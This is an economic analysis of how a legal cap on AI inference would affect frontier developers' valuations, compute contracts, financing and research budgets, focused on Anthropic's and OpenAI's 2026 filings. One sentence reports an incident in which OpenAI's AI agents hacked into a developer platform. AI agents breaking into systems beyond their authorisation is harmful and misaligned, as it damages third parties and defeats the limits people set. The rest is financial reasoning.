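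The IPO price valued Anthropic at about $1.49 trillion, counting all the shares it may still have to issue, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026). That is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculates a multiple of 20.5 for the May valuation, so the company became more valuable mostly because its revenue had grown. At a multiple of 22, each $1 billion of yearly revenue lost to a cap would reduce Anthropic's value by about $22 billion. The multiple would probably fall too, because it reflects expected growth.

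Investors had been expecting a much higher valuation, and over the summer they talked of $2 trillion. By early November the figure was about $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event. Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some investors were discussing only $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. But orders then reached almost seven times the number of shares on offer, and Anthropic set the price above its advertised range of $70 to $78.

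Anthropic's expected valuation fell while its revenue was still rising, though more slowly than before. Interest rates had also risen, and the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had lost 13 percent since early October. Higher interest rates alone can substantially reduce a company's value. Raising the discount rate in the example from 10 to 12 percent lowers the value from $611 billion to $490 billion.

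Expected regulation may also have contributed. KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* reports that technology shares sank after the US midterm elections because investors thought the new Congress would crack down on the industry. If so, lawmakers can affect research funding before they pass any laws. But the other causes were present in the same weeks, and nobody has separated their effects.

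The lower valuation made capital more expensive for Anthropic but not scarce. To raise its $117.6 billion, Anthropic gave new shareholders about 8 percent of the company. At a valuation of $2 trillion, it would have given them about 6 percent. This fits the rationing prediction, at least for a moderate fall in expectations. But if Anthropic's value fell by 84 percent, as in the example, it would be worth about $240 billion and have to give up almost half the company to raise the same amount.

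### OpenAI's funding rounds and delayed listing

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) also lists a $110 billion round in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. That round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Because $730 billion plus $122 billion equals the March valuation of $852 billion, these were probably two stages of one round, and adding them would count most of the money twice.

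OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later postponed it, probably to 2027. According to KRCU, he did so after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into a platform that developers use to share software. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) quotes Altman as wanting to "get our feet under us" first.

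The company turned to private investors instead. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), and then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early December it had raised about $15 billion, according to DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde*. Sostav attributes the smaller target to greater caution among stock-market investors, rising infrastructure costs and possible restrictions on building data centres in the United States.

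OpenAI raised about half of what it wanted when investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off, which gives the starvation prediction some support. That support is limited because OpenAI's valuation was still 47 percent higher than in March. The company also had more than $100 billion in cash, so it didn't need to accept whatever terms investors offered.

The negotiations also show how much a valuation can depend on which revenue figure is used. When OpenAI was seeking $1.4 trillion, Dina reported that its revenue was nearing $70 billion, evidently a run rate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in November it had taken in about $10 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $40 billion a year. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times the first figure, close to Anthropic's multiple, but 35 times the second. The higher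 figure may reflect one strong month or a different way of counting sales, but it is still hard to reconcile with the $13 billion that OpenAI expected for the fourth quarter.

### OpenAI's forecasts to 2030

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect a computing bill of about $600 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July the forecast had risen to $856 billion, yet projected cash burn, the amount by which the company's spending exceeds the money it takes in, had fallen to $278 billion. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* says the cash burn projection covers 2026 to 2030.

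If the computing forecast covers the same years, income would have to pay for at least $578 billion of the $856 billion. Total income would have to exceed that amount because OpenAI has other costs. OpenAI's plan therefore relies on customers and advertisers to pay for most of its future computing power, although its gross profit covered only 29 percent of its research spending in 2025. A lasting cap on serving would undermine that plan.

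OpenAI soon departed from the forecast. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported in December that the company would burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than planned, and another $40 billion in 2027. DonanımHaber reports that the original plan for 2026 was $25 billion and that OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion, 16 percent above earlier forecasts. Expected revenue had thus risen by nearly $5 billion and expected cash burn by $20 billion, so expected spending exceeded the plan by roughly $25 billion.

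OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That averages about $26 billion a quarter, twice what it expected for the last quarter of 2026. If computing were capped near present use, OpenAI could not reach this target unless it earned much more from each chip, for example through advertising or higher prices.

### Anthropic's computing contracts

Tom's Hardware went through Anthropic's October filing and listed the contracts it names, with the conditions under which Anthropic could leave.

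| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | about 161.2 | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | No, except on default |
| Google | at least 114.5 | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers | 125–150 (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
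| Amazon | at least 110 | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | To May 2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only for breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |
| AMD | over 20 (expected) | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |
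| **Total** | **about 782–807** | | |

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* explains. A cap on serving would not reduce these bills, so Anthropic would have good reason to use the spare capacity for research.

Of its large contracts, Anthropic could most easily leave the one with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cancelling it would save money but leave Anthropic's researchers with fewer chips. SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, has the same right to cancel, so Anthropic could lose the capacity while it still wants it.

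In the latest version of its filing, from November 10, Anthropic puts its total commitments at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 30, 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Commitments through 2030 total $451.6 billion, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Anthropic therefore needs to grow substantially just to pay for the capacity it has already ordered.

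Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk on to them. A cap might also interfere with these contracts, because Anthropic could be unable to deliver the capacity it had sold.

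### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to over $900 billion because the company kept signing contracts while it prepared its listing, and because journalists counted different things.

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. The figure covers six partners, and about 80 percent of it is either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Adding the items below gives the total that Tom's Hardware calculated a month later.

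| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Six partners, September draft | 518 |
| Larger SpaceXAI contract | +36 |
| Larger Microsoft and Google contracts | +17 |
| Nscale and Lambda | +86 |
| TPU capacity for delivery in 2028–2031 | +125–150 |
| **Contracts named in the October filing** | **782–807** |

The figure of "over $600 billion" came from a draft that The Wall Street Journal reviewed in October. It matches the $604 billion total from adding Nscale and Lambda to the September total. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a hostile commentary on the Journal's report, adds $150 billion still under negotiation to reach its headline figure of $750 billion.

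MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion equals the upper end of Tom's Hardware's range. Such sums mix minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, so IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the number as a fixed liability.

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in October and reported them as $895.4 billion on November 2. The total includes contracts signed after September and leases that run as late as 2045. It excludes arrangements without a fixed price, which could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the total is for commitments that Anthropic could end or would owe only under certain conditions. The remaining $680 billion or so, about three quarters of the total, is the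 best estimate of what Anthropic must pay regardless of its sales.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The companies that sell the chips and cloud services provide some of the money for these contracts. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of Alder's shares, and Alder spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker gets $10 billion of shares for a net $4 billion in cash. Any other investor would pay the full $10 billion, so a supplier can afford to invest on terms that others would refuse.

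Amazon has this kind of arrangement with Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, $20 billion of it tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital, an investment company. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and supply the company with more than $20 billion of computing capacity. Amazon and Nvidia together provided $80 billion of the money OpenAI raised early in 2026. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* reports that a planned investment in OpenAI from the United Arab Emirates may also come with computing capacity in that country.

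Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic ties financing to revenue. Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, summarising Fortune, gives a standard interest rate of 9 percent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price.

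On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic almost $1.7 billion more a year. Converting at a discount would give Broadcom shares worth about $49 billion. A cap that kept Anthropic's revenue below the agreed level would therefore immediately make some of its financing more expensive, even if no investor changed their mind about the company.

Suppliers would have a reason to keep funding research under a cap on serving, since they earn the same from a chip whether the customer uses it for research or serving. This makes the rationing prediction more plausible for the first years of a cap. But Amazon's promised investment in Anthropic is at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so most of the money still has to come from customers or other investors. Suppliers would also have less to invest if a cap reduced their sales to every developer at once.

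Dependence on suppliers brings another risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, but they also develop competing AI models. Anthropic warns investors that these companies' interests may not match its own, and that it could suffer if they reduced that supply or raised its price.

### Debt backed by developers' promises

Lenders also lend to separate companies that buy chips and lease them to developers. The developers' rent repays the loans, and the lenders can sell the chips if the rent stops.

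Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for Anthropic. A separate company was to issue about $31 billion of senior notes, which are repaid first, and $4.5 billion of riskier notes. Cape Fear Advisors, which reconstructed the deal from other companies' filings, put the debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. In October 2026, several banks and Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

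Broadcom also protects the lenders in the larger deal. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. Suppose Anthropic defaults when $60 billion is outstanding, and the equipment sells for $20 billion. The guaranteed amount is $43.5 billion, so Broadcom pays $23.5 billion and the lenders lose $16.5 billion. If the equipment were worthless, Broadcom would pay $43.5 billion, close to the $43 billion that UA.News gives as Broadcom's maximum liability.

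Data-centre builders also depend on developers' promises. Cape Fear Advisors mention a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky site owned by TeraWulf, a data-centre company. A builder can show lenders the rent it expects from such a lease, but that rent depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying. Anthropic, which is five years old, therefore has to convince lenders that it will still be selling AI services in the 2040s.

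### Warnings and the developers' replies

Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA warns that TPUs would be harder to lease to a new tenant than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, notes that suppliers' guarantees may make a loan safer for an individual lender while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

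An inference cap could make Anthropic more likely to miss its rent while also reducing other developers' need for chips. The equipment would then sell for less, and Broadcom would owe more. If training stayed legal and investors kept funding it, demand from researchers would support chip prices and limit the losses. A cap would then be less dangerous to lenders than a fall in demand for AI as a whole.

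Altman told CNBC that it makes sense for OpenAI to accept losses for a good while, as long as its models keep improving. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to break even only in 2030. The effect of a cap on serving on OpenAI's funding would therefore depend on whether investors would accept Altman's argument if better models could not bring in more customers.

Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power will limit its growth more than a lack of customers will. That is a reasonable answer to people who doubt the demand for AI, but a binding legal cap could stop Anthropic from serving customers who want more Claude. Under such a cap, Amodei's cautious planning would help more than strong demand, because Anthropic has tried to order only what it could pay for if growth were weak. Still, if a permanent cap prevented any growth in serving, the outcome could easily be worse than his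 10th-percentile scenario.

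## What would a cap do to a developer's revenue, its research budget and its customers?

If a cap halved a developer's serving, its revenue would fall by less than half, because the developer could charge more for what remained. If the published estimates of customers' price sensitivity are roughly right, Anthropic's gross profit would hardly change, but its customers would lose about $10 billion in half a year. Anthropic could also move the idle chips to research. The larger threat to its research budget would come later, when it had to pay for computing power it had ordered in expectation of growth.

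### Half the serving at a higher price

Suppose the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the same at every price. A cap cuts the amount served to a fraction *k* of what customers would otherwise buy, and the developer raises its price until demand has shrunk to fit. The price is then *k*^(−1/*e*) times the old one. Since revenue is price times quantity,

new revenue = old revenue × *k*^(1 − 1/*e*)

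If *k* is 0.5 and *e* is 2, the price rises by 41 percent and revenue falls by 29 percent. If *e* is 1, the price doubles and revenue stays the same. The cost of serving halves in both cases.

The table applies this to Anthropic's first half of 2026, when it had revenue of $16.29 billion and serving costs of $2.38 billion. The last column gives customers' total loss, which is the extra they pay for the service they still buy plus the benefit they miss on the service they give up.

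| Elasticity | Price rise | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross profit ($ billion) | Customers' loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 16.3 | 13.9 | – |
| 0.5 | 300% | 32.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 16.3 | 15.1 | 11.3 |
| 1.11 | 87% | 15.2 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 41% | 11.5 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 15% | 9.4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

A cap would leave Anthropic's gross profit unchanged at an elasticity of about 1.12, reduce it at higher elasticities and increase it at lower ones. Even if customers would not pay higher prices, gross profit would fall only by half, to $7 billion. Customers are worse off in every row of the table, and they lose most where Anthropic does best, because a developer can raise prices furthest when its customers have no alternative.

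The same cap would reduce OpenAI's gross profit less than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's 2025 accounts, halving sales at an elasticity of 2 would cut revenue from $13.07 billion to $9.2 billion and serving costs from $7.5 billion to $3.75 billion, so gross profit would fall only from $5.57 billion to $5.5 billion. OpenAI spent 57 cents on serving for every dollar of sales, compared with Anthropic's 15 cents, so it would save more by giving up the sales that customers value least. A developer makes this saving only if it can return the chips or put them to good use.

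### How much customers care about price

The best published estimates of how sales respond to price come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open model (one that anybody can download and run) at different prices, and the prices change from day to day, so the effect of price can be measured while the product stays the same.

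The simplest calculation gives an elasticity of 0.55, but it compares different models, and better models both cost more and sell more. Comparing sellers of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Applied to Anthropic's figures, that range gives a gross profit of anywhere from $21 billion to $12 billion.

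The effect of an industry-wide cap on revenue depends on the price elasticity of the whole market, which none of these estimates measures directly. A customer who leaves one seller of an open model can buy the identical model from another, so even a small price difference may shift a lot of business between sellers. If a cap makes every seller short of capacity, the customer's main alternative is to use less AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore say the elasticity of the whole market is "substantially smaller" than their estimates. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Both points suggest that the industry elasticity is below one, and if so, a cap would raise developers' revenue.

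A cap on the whole industry could let developers earn more by selling less. Competition is one reason Anthropic has not already done this by raising its prices, since it would lose customers to OpenAI or Google if it alone doubled them. An industry-wide cap removes this obstacle and has much the same effect as a cartel that restricts output. A cap on Anthropic alone would not remove it, and an elasticity of 5 or more would then be a better guess than 1.

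Another reason is that developers may be holding prices down to win customers. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers per token, without subscription fees or volume discounts. It interprets this as a sign that they are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. A binding cap would leave a developer unable to serve new customers, so it would have less reason to keep prices low.

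However, customers would find more alternatives over time. If the price doubled, a company that has built its software around Claude would probably pay it next month, but within three years it could rewrite the software to use fewer tokens, switch to a smaller model or hire people. Demirer and colleagues warn that their short-run estimates do not rule out much stronger responses over longer periods. A lasting cap could therefore raise a developer's revenue at first and reduce it later. This makes the estimates weak evidence about lasting caps, where the starvation and rationing predictions differ most.

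These estimates also cover mostly young technology firms, and only open models. Closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, almost never change price after launch, so Demirer and colleagues could not estimate an elasticity for Claude or ChatGPT.

### What would happen to research

At an elasticity of 2, Anthropic's gross profit for the half-year would be $3.6 billion lower. If investors and lenders did not replace that money, Anthropic would have to cut its research spending by 31 to 60 percent, depending on how much of its costs were research. It would not have to cut research spending at an elasticity of 1.11.

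Halving Anthropic's serving would also free chips that cost about $1.2 billion over the half-year. Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for research and internal use, so moving the freed chips there would increase that computing by up to a fifth. OpenAI would gain more. If it divides its computing power evenly between research and inference, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, halving inference would free a quarter of its chips, enough to increase its research computing by half.

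The gross profit in the table already counts the lower serving cost as money saved, so these chips are not an additional gain. If Anthropic has to pay for the chips regardless, it gets the saving as research compute instead of cash. Compute is less useful than cash to a developer that is short of researchers, data or money for salaries. Still, Anthropic could easily use the chips. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Staff could presumably use Claude more if customers used it less, unless the cap covered all inference.

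A cap might also make chips cheaper to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. If a cap reversed that rise, a developer could rent the same number of chips for about 23 percent less. Developers with long contracts would save less because they have already agreed on a price. Chip makers would eventually respond to lower prices by making fewer chips.

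A developer that can afford research may still have less reason to do it. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculate how much a profit-maximising developer should spend on training. In their model, the price of a token is

*p* = *ω* *f*(*q*) − *δt*

Here *q* is the quality of the AI model and *t* is the number of tokens sold. The function *f* translates quality into what customers will pay, *ω* sets how much quality matters to them, and *δ* sets how fast the price falls as the developer sells more. A better AI model earns extra money on every token, so training pays best for a developer that sells many tokens.

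Hao and Merrill let the developer choose how much to sell and do not discuss caps, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a better model lets a developer charge $1 more per million tokens. If it sells 1,000 trillion tokens a year, the improvement is worth $1 billion, and if a cap halves its sales, $500 million. With sales fixed at *T* tokens, and with the logarithmic version of *f*, the most profitable training budget is about

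*αωT*/2

as long as serving costs are small compared with training costs. (*α* measures how quickly quality improves as the AI model gets larger.) Halving *T* then halves the training budget. If serving costs matter, the budget falls by less than half, because large models are expensive to run and that expense counts for less when the developer sells fewer tokens.

This argument supports the starvation prediction even where the cap leaves gross profit untouched. But Hao and Merrill assume a single seller. A developer with rivals also trains new models to keep its customers, and under a cap customers would still pay the most for access to the best model. Hao and Merrill also find that, with the logarithmic version, developers' actual spending is growing faster than profit would justify. Either customers value quality more than that version assumes, or developers have other reasons to train,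 in which case halving the commercial reward would not halve their spending.

### When growth stops and the bills keep rising

A cap set at today's level of serving would not reduce Anthropic's revenue at first. In its latest filing, the company reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It gets this figure by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year, and no outsider has verified the data.

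Anthropic signed its computing contracts on the assumption that this number would grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with a stated amount will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver in full. That total consists of about $37 billion for SpaceXAI, $32 billion for Broadcom, $16 billion for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $7 billion for Microsoft. The estimate spreads each contract's cost evenly over its term, except for SpaceXAI's, which it counts at the full monthly rate.

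The filing's listed commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, which supports an estimate of this size. Less than that is due in the first twelve months, so the financial pressure would increase gradually.

Anthropic could not spend the whole $81 billion on computing. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, and at that rate they would leave $66 billion, which is $37 billion less than the five contracts cost. The SpaceXAI contract, which Anthropic can leave most easily, costs $37 billion a year. Without it, Anthropic could just about pay for the other four, but would have nothing left for salaries or its smaller contracts.

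It could also stop buying expensive short-term capacity, which it would hardly need if it could not serve more customers.

If revenue stayed at $81 billion while the five contracts reached their full cost, Anthropic would bring in 79 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on them. In the third quarter it brought in $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*.

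Most of the money would, however, buy research compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on computing. If serving customers still took at most 27 percent of that, as in the first half, it accounted for at most $11 billion a year. If a cap froze serving at that level, about $92 billion of the $103 billion would go to chips that Anthropic could use only for research and internal work, about three times what it spends on such work now. Even without SpaceXAI, the amount would be $55 billion. As long as Anthropic could pay, a cap on serving alone would therefore give its researchers far more computing power than they have today, though perhaps not more than they would have had without the cap.

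Whether Anthropic could pay for the five contracts depends on how much prices rise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Suppose that, without a cap, Anthropic would have reached $195 billion by selling 2.4 times as much as now at today's prices. Freezing serving at the present level makes *k* equal to 1/2.4. At an elasticity of 2, growing demand would raise prices by 55 percent and bring revenue to $126 billion. That is $69 billion short of the target, but it would leave about $102 billion after partner fees and marketing, almost exactly the cost of the five contracts. At an elasticity of 1, prices would rise enough for Anthropic to reach its target while serving no more than it does today.

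Prices per token have been falling. If Anthropic would have halved its prices by 2028 without a cap, it would have had to sell 4.8 times as many tokens to reach $195 billion, and freezing the number of tokens would hold revenue to $89 billion. But a cap on computing power does not freeze the number of tokens. If prices would have halved because each chip could serve twice as many tokens, the capped chips could do so too, and revenue would again be $126 billion. A developer under such a cap would therefore have a strong reason to direct its research at making models cheaper to run.

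Some of the growth lost to a cap might never have happened without one. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown. In October, an attendee of Anthropic's investor presentation told Reuters that the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by year-end, while PYMNTS reported that investors had cut their own forecasts to about $74 billion. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, according to UA.News, so a shortfall would not stop its research immediately.

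### Which users would lose access

A developer under a cap would probably cut free access first, but free access accounted for at most about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on serving outside users in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had to halve that spending and ended free access, it would still have to cut service to paying customers by 37 percent. At an elasticity of 2, its gross profit would then be $11.5 billion, compared with $10.3 billion if it instead halved service to paying customers and kept a smaller free version.

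A developer would probably give up small customers next. In the first half of 2026, more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year brought in $12 billion, or 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. Everyone else, from individual subscribers to small firms, paid about $4.3 billion. That is a lot of revenue to lose, but large customers are cheaper to deal with and can promise minimum payments years ahead, which a developer with fixed bills would value.

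To a developer with scarce chips, though, a customer's size matters less than how much the customer pays per hour of chip time. A subscriber who uses Claude all day for a fixed monthly fee brings in far less per hour than one who pays the same fee and asks one question a week. Tighter usage limits would cut unprofitable use without losing many subscribers, so the developer would probably impose them before raising prices for everyone.

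The uses that disappeared would be the ones people pay least for, which are not always the least useful. Demirer and colleagues found that users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting websites to appear higher in search results), compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. On these figures, higher prices might drive out legal work before search engine optimisation.

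The averages are not enough to support that conclusion, because they show only what users paid, and somebody who pays $0.16 for legal help might be willing to pay far more. Cheap tokens also tend to come from small models that need fewer chips, so the legal user may pay as much per chip as the marketer does. A cap on computing power would push many users towards smaller models before it drove them away. Switching would suit translators better than programmers, who tend to use models close to the frontier.

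Many of those affected by a cap would have no connection with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 percent. The computing power these five did not use probably went to smaller developers, companies that run open models, and AI for uses such as images, biology, robotics and recommending content. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, mainly because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips.

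A cap on all commercial inference would fall largely on companies that do not fund frontier research. A hospital supplier that runs a model to read scans would compete with ChatGPT for the same limited capacity. Lawmakers could exempt such companies by capping only frontier developers, but customers could then switch to the exempt suppliers, so frontier developers could not raise their prices much.

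A broad cap today would not fall mainly on frontier developers and their customers, but one in 2031 could, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding chips faster than the rest of the world. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies' combined share of the world's AI computing power starts at 20 percent and grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five.

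### Auctions, price controls and open models

The estimates so far assume that developers receive their quotas free and keep the whole price rise. A government could instead auction permits to use chips for serving. Suppose bidders push the cost of a permit up until it equals the price rise caused by the cap. Anthropic would then sell half as much and keep only the old price on each sale. At any elasticity, that would leave it with $8.1 billion of revenue and, after $1.2 billion of serving costs, $7 billion of gross profit. The government would collect the revenue from the price rise, which is $3.4 billion at an elasticity of 2 or $8.1 billion at an elasticity of 1.

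Developers might bid even more. At the old price, Anthropic earned 85 cents above serving cost on every dollar of sales, so it would rather pay a high price for a permit than go without. In a highly competitive auction, the government could take most of the gross profit. At an elasticity of 1, Anthropic would keep $15.1 billion in the half-year under free quotas and $7 billion or less under an auction. Someone who wanted a cap to reduce research spending would therefore prefer an auction to free quotas, which would better protect research. Customers would pay the same high prices either way, though the government could give them some of the auction proceeds.

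If developers could trade their free quotas, serving would shift to the developer that earned the most per chip. Based on the available accounts, that is Anthropic, which earned about four times as much as OpenAI per dollar of serving cost. OpenAI could then sell some of its quota to Anthropic, fund itself partly with the proceeds and use its own chips for research.

Governments might also forbid developers to raise their prices. Anthropic's gross profit would again fall to $7 billion, but the customers who got service would keep the money. Many others would be unable to buy at the old price, so developers would have to ration service through waiting lists, usage limits or long contracts. Some developers might also quietly serve a weaker model at the same price.

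Price controls would weaken a developer's incentive to do research more than any other cap design. If the controls also covered new models, a developer could not charge more for a better model. It also could not sell more while demand already exceeded its capacity, so only a model that was cheaper to run would pay for itself.

Customers could also run open models themselves. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores. If the cap did not cover customers who ran open models on rented or purchased chips, many might switch to them rather than pay a frontier developer more.

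Past behaviour suggests that not all customers would rush to switch to open models. Despite the price difference, open models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter had fallen to about 25 percent by December 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) similarly found that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens at an average of six times the price of open models. Customers who already pay that much more evidently value something in closed models that test scores don't measure, and a further price rise of 41 percent might not make them switch. Usage limits might, because a customer who cannot get enough Claude at any price has to find another model.

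The largest customers could also switch to their own models. Business Standard reports that Meta and Microsoft, both important customers of Anthropic, have been using more of their own AI tools. When Meta runs its own model for its own staff, it is not serving anyone outside the company, so a cap on serving would not apply. Anthropic could therefore lose some of its best customers to in-house models that the cap doesn't cover.

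The more easily customers can leave, the closer the result comes to the bottom row of the table. With an elasticity of 5, Anthropic's gross profit falls to $8.2 billion, while customers lose only $1.7 billion because they switch to something nearly as good. A cap that exempts open models, presumably to protect users, would therefore take more money away from frontier research than a cap without the exemption.

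## Which developers could keep training without serving revenue?

Google and Meta could keep training for as long as their other businesses do well, because their AI labs probably use less than a fifth of the cash those businesses bring in. Anthropic's savings would last between two and twenty years, depending mainly on whether it has to pay for all the computing power it has ordered. OpenAI's would last roughly one to four years. The largest Chinese developers have parent companies that can pay for training, and a shortage of chips limits these developers more than a shortage of money.

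These estimates assume that serving brings in no revenue, which is harsher than any likely cap. A developer that kept half its serving could still earn a large gross profit. But the extreme case shows which developers need customers and how soon they would need them.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Operating cash flow and free cash flow are better guides than profit to what a parent company can afford. Operating cash flow is the money a company's ordinary business brings in before it pays for buildings and equipment, and free cash flow is what remains after that capital spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $40.8 billion from its operations but reported net income of $112.1 billion. According to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*, it had recorded $98 billion of gains on shares it had not sold.

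| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Operating cash flow minus all cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 42 | 76 | −34 | 46 | −4 |
| Alphabet | about 42 | 51 | −9 | 31 | 12 |
| Meta | 33 | 35 | −2 | – | 33 |
| Microsoft | at most 64 | 45 | 19 | 33 | at most 31 |

Most of these figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and Amazon's capital spending comes from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. For Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, operating cash flow is calculated as free cash flow plus capital spending. For Microsoft, this sum is an upper limit because its capital spending includes leased equipment that it pays for over several years.

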